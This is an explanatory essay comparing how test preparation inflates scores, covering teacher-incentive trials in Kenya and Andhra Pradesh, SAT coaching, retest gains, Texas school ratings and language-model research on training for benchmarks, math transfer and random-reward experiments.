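In 1998 a Dutch aid organisation, International Child Support, began offering prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, which it had picked at random from 100 that the education ministry considered especially in need of help. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compares these schools with the other 50 over the two years of the programme and the year after.

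The prizes went to whole schools, either for high average marks on the district's exams in grades 4 to 8 or for improvement. Each teacher at a top school received a suit worth about $51, and teachers at other winning schools received tableware, tea sets or bed linen. The prizes were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, and nearly half of the schools won one. To stop schools from leaving out weak pupils, the organisers gave any enrolled pupil who missed an exam 0 in English and 15 out of 100 in each of the other six subjects, where guessing would earn about 25.

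By the second year, the score that determined the prizes was 0.22 SD higher in the prize schools than in the others. About two thirds of that difference came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. Pupils who sat them averaged 38 marks, while an absent pupil was counted as scoring about 13, so each extra candidate added about 25 marks to a school's total. Participation was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, which raised their average by about 1.8 marks, or 0.14 SD. The dropout rate had not changed, so the extra candidates were children already enrolled.

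Among pupils who took the district exams, those in the prize schools scored about 0.14 SD higher. The aid organisation also offered all 100 schools a free exam in English and mathematics that did not count towards the prizes. On that exam, the prize schools' lead was close to zero. The district exams were almost entirely multiple choice, while the separate exam that year was mostly fill-in-the-blank. A year earlier, when both were multiple choice, the prize schools' lead was about 0.05 SD on each, too small to distinguish from chance.

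The English part of the separate exam contained some harder multiple-choice questions. Pupils in the prize schools did 3.6 percentage points better than the others on these and 2.2 points better on the blanks. This fits teachers' advice in exam-preparation sessions never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered, but there were only four of these harder questions.

Unannounced visits found no improvement in teachers' attendance, although the typical absence rate was about 20 percent. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. The clearest change was an increase in preparation sessions on evenings, weekends and holidays. In the second year, headmasters in the prize schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report them.

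In the year after the prizes ended, the prize schools' lead in participation disappeared. Their lead in exam marks shrank to 0.09 SD, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from the earlier 0.14 SD. *Teacher incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2003), an earlier version of the paper, stated that pupils did not retain their gains. The more careful 2010 version says that the data can't rule out full retention.

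### Bonuses for teachers in Andhra Pradesh

A larger trial in southern India had more encouraging results. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools representative of rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress. In another 100, all the teachers shared a bonus for the school's average progress, and the remaining 100 had no bonuses.

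A teacher earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in mathematics and language, although the first five points did not count in the first year. The average bonus was about 3 percent of a year's salary. Outside examiners gave the tests and marked them centrally.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 SD in mathematics and 0.17 SD in Telugu, the state's main language. Across both subjects combined, individual bonuses produced a lead of 0.28 SD and school-wide bonuses 0.15 SD.

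Muralidharan and Sundararaman designed the tests to detect narrow preparation. About 70 percent of the questions were "mechanical" and looked like textbook exercises. The rest were "conceptual" and tested the same skills in an unfamiliar way. A mechanical question might ask for 6 × 4, while a conceptual one might show a partly hidden grid of tiles and ask how many there are altogether. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both kinds, with no significant difference between the two gains.

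Repeated questions made little difference to the bonus schools' lead either. In the second year, these schools led by 4.3 percentage points on questions that had appeared in an earlier test and by 3.9 points on new ones. They led by 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 3.7 on the rest. The only clear sign of exam technique was in that year's language test, where they led by 4.2 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 on the others.

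The bonus schools also did better in subjects that earned no bonus, by 0.11 SD in science and 0.18 SD in social studies. If teachers had taken time from these subjects, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when tasks compete, the scores should have fallen. Improvement in mathematics and language accounted for nearly all of the gain, and language seems to have mattered more, especially for social studies. In a national survey, nearly 60 percent of rural Indian children aged 6 to 14 could not read at second-grade level, and learning to read in language lessons would also help such children read their science textbooks.

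### Why the results differ

The results of the two trials may differ less than they seem to. In Kenya, the difference between the gains on the two exams was not statistically significant, so some real learning may have gone undetected.

The Indian tests were also a weaker check than the Kenyan one. The conceptual questions counted towards the bonus, and after the first year teachers had some idea of what they looked like. The science and social studies tests did not count, but Glewwe and colleagues point out that exam technique may have helped there too, since some questions were multiple choice. Such technique could explain only part of the Indian gains, because pupils improved nearly as much on questions that were not multiple choice.

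Teachers' expectations about how long the programmes would last may also have mattered. Both ran for two years at first, but the Kenyan one was explicitly temporary, and the organisers initially planned it for a single year. Indian teachers heard that theirs would probably continue. A teacher who expects the prizes to stop in October has little reason to spend months on reading skills that will only raise scores the following year.

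The size of the rewards is harder to compare. A Kenyan prize was worth about 2 to 4 percent of a year's salary, but half the schools won nothing. The Kenyan prizes also went to whole schools. Indian schools with shared bonuses gained 0.15 SD, almost the same as the Kenyan schools gained on the rewarded exam. Individual bonuses may therefore explain why the average Indian gain was larger, but not why it spread further.

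Teachers in India also prepared pupils for the test. In bonus schools, 64 percent said they had done something special for it, compared with 32 percent in other schools. More teachers in bonus schools mentioned extra homework (42 against 20 percent), practice tests (30 against 14 percent) and classes outside school hours (16 against 5 percent). As in Kenya, attendance did not improve, and classroom observers saw no difference in teaching.

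The Kenyan teachers' claims about homework are a reason to be wary of what teachers report. But the Indian interviewers asked both groups the same questions before anyone knew the results, and pupils gained more when their teachers reported extra classes or practice tests. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that preparing for exams is so central to Indian schooling that it may differ little from good teaching. If so, the same bonuses could do more harm in a system where exam preparation would replace better teaching. They also report that randomised trials of bonuses in New York and Tennessee found no effect on learning.

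### Coaching for admissions tests

Researchers have studied coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, for much longer. Each main section has a top score of 800 and a standard deviation of roughly 100 points. Education Week reported in 2001 that students with private tutors improved their mathematics scores by 19 points more than students without them. The tutored students also tended to be richer, more motivated and better prepared, so they might have improved more even without tutoring.

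Derek Briggs, who has studied SAT coaching for many years, cites a review by DerSimonian and Laird that found coaching effects four to five times larger in studies without a control group than in those with a matched or randomised one. The estimates below are in points per section, and all use some form of comparison. They come from a survey of earlier research in *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025). The figures for Becker's review were converted from standard deviations.

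| Evidence | Verbal | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National survey data on tutors and commercial courses, adjusted for students' backgrounds | No clear effect | 13 to 15 |
| Becker's 1990 review of studies of coaching programmes | About 9 | About 16 |
| Montgomery and Lilly's 2012 review of ten experimental studies | 23.5 | 32.7 |

A reasonable estimate is therefore 10 to 35 points in mathematics and somewhat less in verbal skills. The experiments support the upper end, but they date from 1970 to 2000, and the test has changed since then. They also provide little evidence about the courses that families pay for, because the randomised studies in Briggs's review covered coaching in schools and by computer. The evidence on commercial coaching was observational.

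Hao and colleagues also combined 28 studies of preparation for many kinds of large educational tests. On average, preparation raised scores by 0.26 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Only some of these studies assigned students at random, so the average is less reliable than the results of the Kenyan and Indian trials. The effect varied with whether a programme used workbooks or taught exam technique, but there was little evidence that sample questions and practice tests mattered.

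### Retaking a similar test

People also score higher just from having taken a test before, even without any teaching in between. Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns combined 40 studies in 1984 and found that taking a practice test raised later scores by 0.42 SD if the second test was identical and by 0.23 SD if it was a different version. The 0.19 SD difference is a rough measure of the gain from having seen the particular questions. The other 0.23 SD carries over to new questions of the same type.

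Later reviews of cognitive ability tests give similar figures. Hausknecht and colleagues put the gain from retaking a test at 0.26 SD, and Scharfen and colleagues found gains of up to 0.5 SD after several attempts, with little improvement after the third. Retest estimates like these largely compare the same people's scores across sittings, without random assignment. Hao and colleagues doubt that practice tests alone would raise scores as much on a test of subject knowledge, which takes longer to build up.

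In Koretz's 1991 study, practice might have raised pupils' scores on the parallel form and so hidden the effect of boredom. But the practice effect for a different version of a test is 0.23 SD, only about half of the gap between scores on the district's test and the older one, so boredom is unlikely to explain all of that gap.

### How much of the gain carries over

The transfer share was close to zero in Kenya, where teachers added preparation sessions for a multiple-choice exam and the second exam had a different format. This estimate is very uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the second exam runs from a loss of 0.14 SD to a gain of 0.11 SD, compared with a gain of 0.14 SD on the rewarded exam. The results are consistent with anything from serious neglect of the untested material to a transfer share of about 0.8.

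In Andhra Pradesh, transfer to the unrewarded subjects was clearly positive. The two rewarded subjects gained 0.22 SD on average, while science gained about half as much and social studies about 0.8 times as much. These ratios are approximate, because each test has its own scale and only the older pupils took the science and social studies tests. They also describe transfer between subjects, which is usually harder to achieve than transfer within one. Judging the schools' teaching in general by the mathematics and language results would have been slightly too optimistic.

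Most of the coaching studies lack a second test, so they measure how much scores rise but not what share of the rise transfers to other tests. Hao and colleagues describe four possible sources of the rise: familiarity with the test, exam technique, knowledge of the tested content and broader cognitive ability. Familiarity and technique would add almost nothing to what a student can do outside the test, whereas broader ability would help with many subjects.

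An older review by Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and Kulik suggests that broader coaching might raise scores more. Short courses aimed at the test added 0.17 SD, longer ones with drill 0.43 SD, and training in broad cognitive skills 0.66 SD. But 22 of the 30 studies were of short courses, and only one was of broad training.

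## Experiments that deliberately prepare models for a test

Researchers can give several language models the same training and then see which scores highest, an experiment that those who study coaching can't run on every student. Anyone can copy a model whose parameters are public, train the copy on chosen material and keep the original for comparison. Researchers have used such experiments to estimate how much of a benchmark score comes from preparation, and to find out how training on one kind of task affects performance on others.

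### Fifty-six models and one course of preparation

Newer language models often beat older ones that used just as much computation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, asked how much of that lead came from training on the test task. They tested 56 base models, which are pretrained models whose developers report no fine-tuning, on MMLU and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters.

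They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as mixing instructions into pretraining or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. Moving the date by a few months did not change the results much.

To compare old and new models at equal computation, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

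A is a model's accuracy. C is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The term r is the score from pure guessing, which is 25 percent on MMLU's four-option questions. Models do no better than that until log C reaches the threshold c, and after that accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computation. The last term, ε, is the part of a model's accuracy that the other terms don't explain.

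Suppose that models score 25 percent on MMLU, the level of chance, until they reach 10²² training operations, and then gain 15 points for every tenfold increase. An older model with 10²⁴ operations would score 25 + 2 × 15 = 55 percent, and a newer one with the same number would score 55 + θ. The actual estimates of θ were about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same preparatory material, going through it three times. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematical examples. On both benchmarks, the newer models' lead became too small to distinguish from zero. Some older models that had scored no better than guessing gained more than ten points, while newer models gained comparatively little, as we would expect if they had already been trained on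 similar material.

Equal preparation also changed the GSM8K ranking, moving models by an average of 7.7 places and one model by 21. With equal preparation, progress since November 2023, measured by the best score available for a given amount of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size. That measure leaves out a real improvement in model size. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times as large and used similar computation in training, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

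### Making the gap appear and disappear

Because the models were split by date rather than at random, the newer ones may have differed from the older ones in other ways. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to produce the gap themselves. They used only models from before November 2023 and fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the same material as before. The copies beat the unprepared models by slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then gave both groups further fine-tuning, the lead disappeared.

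This shows that practice on the task is enough to create a lead of that size, and that equal preparation can remove it. It doesn't prove that the newer models got their lead this way, because most developers keep their training data secret.

The second check changed the questions instead of the models. ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both have four answers per question, but researchers usually score them by a "cloze" method that never shows the model the options. For the question "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?", the researcher computes the probability the model assigns to "carbon dioxide" as a continuation, does the same for "helium" and the other answers, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. MMLU prompts, by contrast, list all four options with letters, and the model has to pick one.

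Newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag when scored with the cloze method. After the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it with the cloze method.

If the newer models had memorised answers such as "carbon dioxide", they should have led in both formats. They led only on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that their advantage came from practice with that format. The fine-tuning results also support this explanation. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, which had closed the gap on MMLU, also closed it on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag, and general practice with a format shouldn't close a gap caused by memorised answers. Pupils in Koretz's 1991 study likewise did well on new questions of the familiar type and worse when the same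 content came in another form.

The 19-point lead on GSM8K is harder to interpret, because its word problems have no multiple-choice options to remove. A model trained on 600,000 mathematical examples may have become better at arithmetic. The experiment shows that older models could catch up when given the same training, but it included no audit test to measure how far that training carried over to other mathematics.

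The study also covers only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, several generations older than today's, and concentrates on two benchmarks. However, the researchers found similar results on five harder benchmarks and with 36 models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had done this had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. Since nobody can reliably detect what a model has practised, the researchers recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

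### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities of language models seem to emerge suddenly with scale. Small models score no better than chance on a benchmark, but above a certain size, scores climb quickly. In the equation, this happens at the threshold c. For the older models on MMLU, the threshold was about 10²² operations, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The threshold fell as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave these models more practice. After 64,000 examples, it was about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and about a seventeenth of its original level. The relationship between computation and accuracy also became much more regular. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 63 percent of the variation in scores before the practice and 95 percent afterwards.

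Other researchers had blamed sudden jumps in performance on all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. But the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a score that gives partial credit based on the probability a model assigns to the right answer. The jump mostly disappeared under the cloze method. So small models had probably learned some of the answers but couldn't yet handle the multiple-choice format, like a pupil who knows the material but has never seen a multiple-choice test. This explains the jump on MMLU well but doesn't rule out sudden jumps in other abilities.

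### Rankings after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They wanted to see whether the models would then rank in a similar order on different benchmarks.

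They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. The benchmarks agree on five of the six pairs and disagree about B and C. Tau is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, or (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

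The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 when the researchers tested the models as they were and 0.76 after equal preparation. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time before preparation and 88 percent afterwards, so about half of the disagreements disappeared. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest increases was for NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark whose average tau with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately at first, and their tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

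Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a single number per model could account for its scores on all 24 benchmarks. Before the preparation, the best such number explained 70 percent of the variation. Afterwards it explained 86 percent, or 93 percent among Qwen models alone. Models with more pretraining computation had a higher value for this number. Much of the models' apparent strength in particular subjects may therefore have come from differences in preparation.

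To test whether fine-tuning had made the models artificially alike, the researchers measured how well each model predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, the ranking on this text before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (tau = 0.78), so fine-tuning mostly revealed an order that already existed. The evidence is weaker for models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions (tau = 0.51).

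The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The largest will beat the smallest at almost anything, so a single factor would probably explain less among models of similar size. The range of sizes can't account for the increase from 70 to 86 percent, since the same models were tested both times. The choice of benchmarks may have contributed a little, because Zhang and colleagues dropped six that showed anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Equal preparation works worst in these cases.

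### What a buyer still needs to know

Giving every model the same preparation before a test measures what each can achieve after training for the task, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Guanhua Zhang's *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* compares ordinary testing to an exam for which only some students happen to have taken a matching course. If all the students take the same course first, the exam shows who learns best.

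A buyer's choice of model may depend on whether the buyer plans to fine-tune it. Suppose fine-tuning raises model A's score from 80 to 82 percent and model B's from 70 to 86 percent. A law firm that plans to train a model on its own contracts should prefer B, if the benchmark resembles its work. A firm that wants to use the model right away should prefer A, even though A's lead came from practice, provided the practice also helps with the firm's own documents.

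Preparing every model equally for a test makes the comparison between them fairer, but it also raises all their scores, which may become more inflated as a result. Someone buying a finished model still needs to try it on tasks like the ones it will do. The method also can't be used on many products, because some commercial providers don't readily let customers fine-tune their models and many newer benchmarks come without training questions.

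### Training on mathematics alone

Training a model on one subject and testing it on others gives a direct estimate of the transfer share. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 published models that did well in mathematics and found that, in most of them, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B, a base model with 14 billion parameters.

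They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers to mathematics problems. They trained another to imitate a larger model's written solutions to the same problems. Then they tested both on four benchmarks in each of three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. These are the average changes in percentage points, calculated from the individual scores:

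| Training method | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards for correct answers | +26 | +21 | +8 |
| Imitation of a larger model's reasoning | +22 | +15 | −25 |

Both copies improved a lot in mathematics, but training by imitation made one of them much worse at simpler tasks. That copy's internal activity and word choice also drifted further from the original model's. The copy trained with rewards seems to have a transfer share of 0.8 to other reasoning, which would be remarkably high.

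Most of the 21-point average gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning benchmark, ACPBench, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with mathematics problems from the same collection. Their trained model scored about the same on ACPBench, 66.1, but the untrained model scored 54.3. The earlier test probably understated what the model could do before training, perhaps because the model didn't answer in the expected form. With the higher starting score, the average gain falls to about 10 points, and the transfer share falls from 0.8 to about 0.4.

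Cheng and colleagues also gave the same training to a model from another family, Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters. The results, in percent, often went in opposite directions:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
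| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 25.6 |

Huan and colleagues had found that training with rewards slightly improved how well Qwen followed instructions, from 69.2 to 70.0 percent on IFEval, but Cheng and colleagues found a loss of almost seven points. Their version also learned less mathematics, scoring 33 percent on AIME 2024 compared with 56 for Huan's, so the two experiments differ in more than the tests. Even so, we can no longer safely say that reward training leaves other abilities intact. It still did much less damage than imitation, which lowered Gemma's score on CodeContests from 24.4 to 6.9 percent. Some of the imitating models' scores fell to zero, which looks more like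 a failure to give answers in the required form than a total loss of knowledge.

Adding about 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's 48,000 mathematics problems raised its CodeContests score from 23.6 to 30.2 percent and its AIME 2024 score from 33.1 to 46.2. Its tool use got slightly worse.

Transfer also depends on its direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on one of four kinds of problem. Mathematics scores improved whichever kind they used, while logic and puzzle scores improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles. A mathematics benchmark would therefore make almost any training look broadly useful. Transfer seems more dependable between similar tasks. In every category tested in *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on some tasks improved performance on others in the same category.

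### Choosing between methods the model already has

Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by supposing that reward training mainly changes how often a model uses each of the methods it already has. In their simplified mathematical model, training keeps the methods that worked on the training problems, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. On a new problem that looks similar to the model, the chance of choosing a method that works becomes

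P(kept and works) / P(kept)

where both probabilities come from the model before training. Suppose a model searches through all the possibilities 50 percent of the time, uses algebra 30 percent of the time and draws a diagram 20 percent of the time. If only algebra and diagrams work on the training problems, training drops the search. On a new task that needs a diagram, the chance of choosing well doubles from 0.2 to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. On a task that needs a search, it falls from 0.5 to zero. The training is the same in both cases, and whether it transfers depends on the task.

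The solutions partly fit this account. On 240 questions, with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But about 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods may have been either rare before training or new.

Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps to distinguish how reliably it solves problems from how many it can solve at all. On AIME 2024, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt roughly doubled after training, from 16 to 33 percent. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 25. Training had made the model much more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without increasing the number of problems it could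 solve. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the untrained model almost always failed, training raised the success rate from 4 to 10 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Similarly, a pupil who becomes more reliable on problems they could already solve has improved, but this is little evidence that they can solve harder ones.

### Rewards that carry no information

In the summer of 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a model's mathematics scores rose sharply even when its rewards had nothing to do with correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It solved 49.4 percent of them before training. The gains depended surprisingly little on what earned a reward:

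| What earned a reward in training | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards. Qwen's gains also shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised its score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

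Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65 percent of answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9 percent of those answers and in 28.0 percent of the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in about 95 percent. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that increase alone would have raised its score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without any training.

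But a coin toss should reward code and plain words equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping, a safeguard in the training method that limits how much any word's probability can grow in one step. With a limit of 20 percent, a probability of 50 percent can rise to 60 percent, but a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. Over many random steps, they argue, this favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed the limit, the steady improvement disappeared, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

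Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to contamination. They gave the same Qwen model the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none. The researchers then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen. It improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same idea, proposing that meaningless rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

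Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score was misleadingly low. The untrained model did much better without the standard template for chat messages, and much of the apparent gain from training only raised the score to that level. This part of the gain corrected an error caused by an unfamiliar format, as the first gains on Kentucky's new state test may have done.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that clipping is too weak to teach a model anything useful by itself. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen can't explain. In their account, a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less harm. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to quirks of the training method and the tests,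 and who found that random rewards sometimes made models worse.

In the most informative experiment so far, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its pretraining and trained each on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Near the end of the main stage of pretraining, rewarding correct answers raised the score by an average of 79.5 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 4.3. Early in the next stage, in which the Allen Institute added more specialised data, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points. Leaked answers can't explain this larger gain, because the problems were new.

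That next stage included GSM8K's training questions and similar synthetic problems. Mao and colleagues don't single out this data as the cause, but the timing suggests that random rewards help a model use practice it has already had. But the effect is erratic. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of the 26.8-point gain, and at some later points random rewards lowered the average score.

Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more. On one set of answers, it gained 13.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version. The number of mistakes rewarded by accident was identical, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference on its own.

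In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with meaningless strings but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23 percent. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless strings, so the successful runs must have made it better at using what it already knew. People who retake a test also score higher without any teaching in between, though their gains are much smaller.

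*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. Whatever the cause, random rewards can serve as a placebo. For Qwen on MATH-500, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, so less than 8 points of the gain depended on knowing which answers were right. For OLMo 2 near the end of its main pretraining, random rewards produced about a twentieth of the gain, and the remaining 75 points depended on knowing the right answers.

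## Results outside any test: later lives and real work

A second test can show whether a gain carries over to other questions, but it can't reveal coaching that raises scores on both tests. States teach mathematics in the hope that pupils will cope at college and find good jobs, not so that they can answer NAEP questions. Companies likewise buy AI models to get work done. The final check on a score is therefore an outcome outside any test, such as a degree, a wage or a piece of software that people use.

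These outcomes also have drawbacks. Earnings depend on family, luck and the local economy as well as schooling, and researchers have to wait years to see them. A company's output depends on its staff as well as its AI. So a good outcome can confirm that a gain was worth having but leave its cause unclear.

### Pressure on high schools in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas pupils' scores rose much faster on the state exam than on NAEP. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, followed 887,713 pupils who entered the state's public high schools between 1995 and 1999, using records that link school results to college enrolment and wages in Texas.

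The state rated each high school by the share of tenth graders who passed exams in reading, writing and mathematics. It also calculated separate pass rates for white, black, Hispanic and poor pupils, and based the school's rating on the lowest rate in any subject. More than 90 percent of the time, that rate was in mathematics. To avoid the label "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25 percent in 1995, and this minimum rose by 5 points a year to 50 percent in 2000. To earn the label "Recognized", it needed 70 percent at first and 80 percent from 1998. Newspapers printed the ratings in full-page spreads. A Low-Performing school could lose its principal or even close, though the state rarely imposed these penalties.

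Because the bar rose, Deming and colleagues could compare pupils from years when their school was at risk of falling short with similar pupils from the same school's safe years. They predicted each school's pass rate from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores, and held that prediction fixed for all five years. A school with a predicted rate of 35 percent, give or take 2.5 points, was safe in 1995, had an even chance of falling short in 1997, when the bar reached 35 percent, and was very likely to fall short in 1998. The researchers counted every pupil under the first high school he or she attended, so a school could not improve its results by pushing pupils out.

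Pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam were affected most, and in opposite directions:

| Outcome for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School within reach of "Recognized" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time (points) | +4.7 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Attended a four-year college (points) | +1.9 | −1.8 |
| Earned a bachelor's degree (points) | +1.3 | −0.7 |
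| Yearly earnings at about age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

About 10 percent of these pupils normally attended a four-year college, so an increase of 1.9 percentage points is a rise of about a fifth. They earned about $14,000 a year on average at 25, so the loss of $748 is about 5 percent. Pupils who had passed their eighth-grade exams showed no clear long-run effect from either kind of pressure.

In a second set of estimates, which also uses changes in each school's intake, the benefits are more evenly spread between weak and strong pupils, and the loss in college attendance near the Recognized line is larger, at 2.8 points. Effects were close to zero at schools that would have been at risk because of one group of pupils if that group had been large enough to count towards the rating. This is good evidence that the rating itself caused the changes at other schools.

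### The cheapest way to a better rating

Deming and colleagues think that schools chose the easiest way to reach a higher rating, and that the easiest way depended on how many failing pupils kept them from it. At the time, Texas did not count the scores of pupils in special education. If a school had 114 tenth graders, the average for schools within reach of the Recognized rating, and 89 of them passed, its pass rate would be 78 percent. Moving three of the failing pupils into special education would raise the rate to 89 out of 111, or just over 80 percent, and the school would be rated Recognized without having taught its pupils anything more.

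The schools at risk of a Low-Performing rating were larger, averaging 212 pupils per year group, and many more of their pupils were failing. If 74 of 212 pass and the required pass rate is 40 percent, the school would have to exempt 27 pupils to reach it, so teaching mathematics may be easier.

The records fit this account. In schools within reach of a Recognized rating, weak pupils became 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade, more than doubling the usual rate of 2 percent. They also completed fewer mathematics courses. Adjusting for special-education placement eliminated the long-run losses from the estimates.

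In schools at risk of a Low-Performing rating, pupils completed more mathematics courses, including algebra II and precalculus, which are well beyond the exit exam's roughly eighth-grade level. There is some evidence that these schools also put extra staff into remedial classes. Adjusting for the extra courses removes nearly all of the estimated effect on degrees and earnings, and about half of the effect on college attendance. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because pupils who take precalculus may differ in other ways too.

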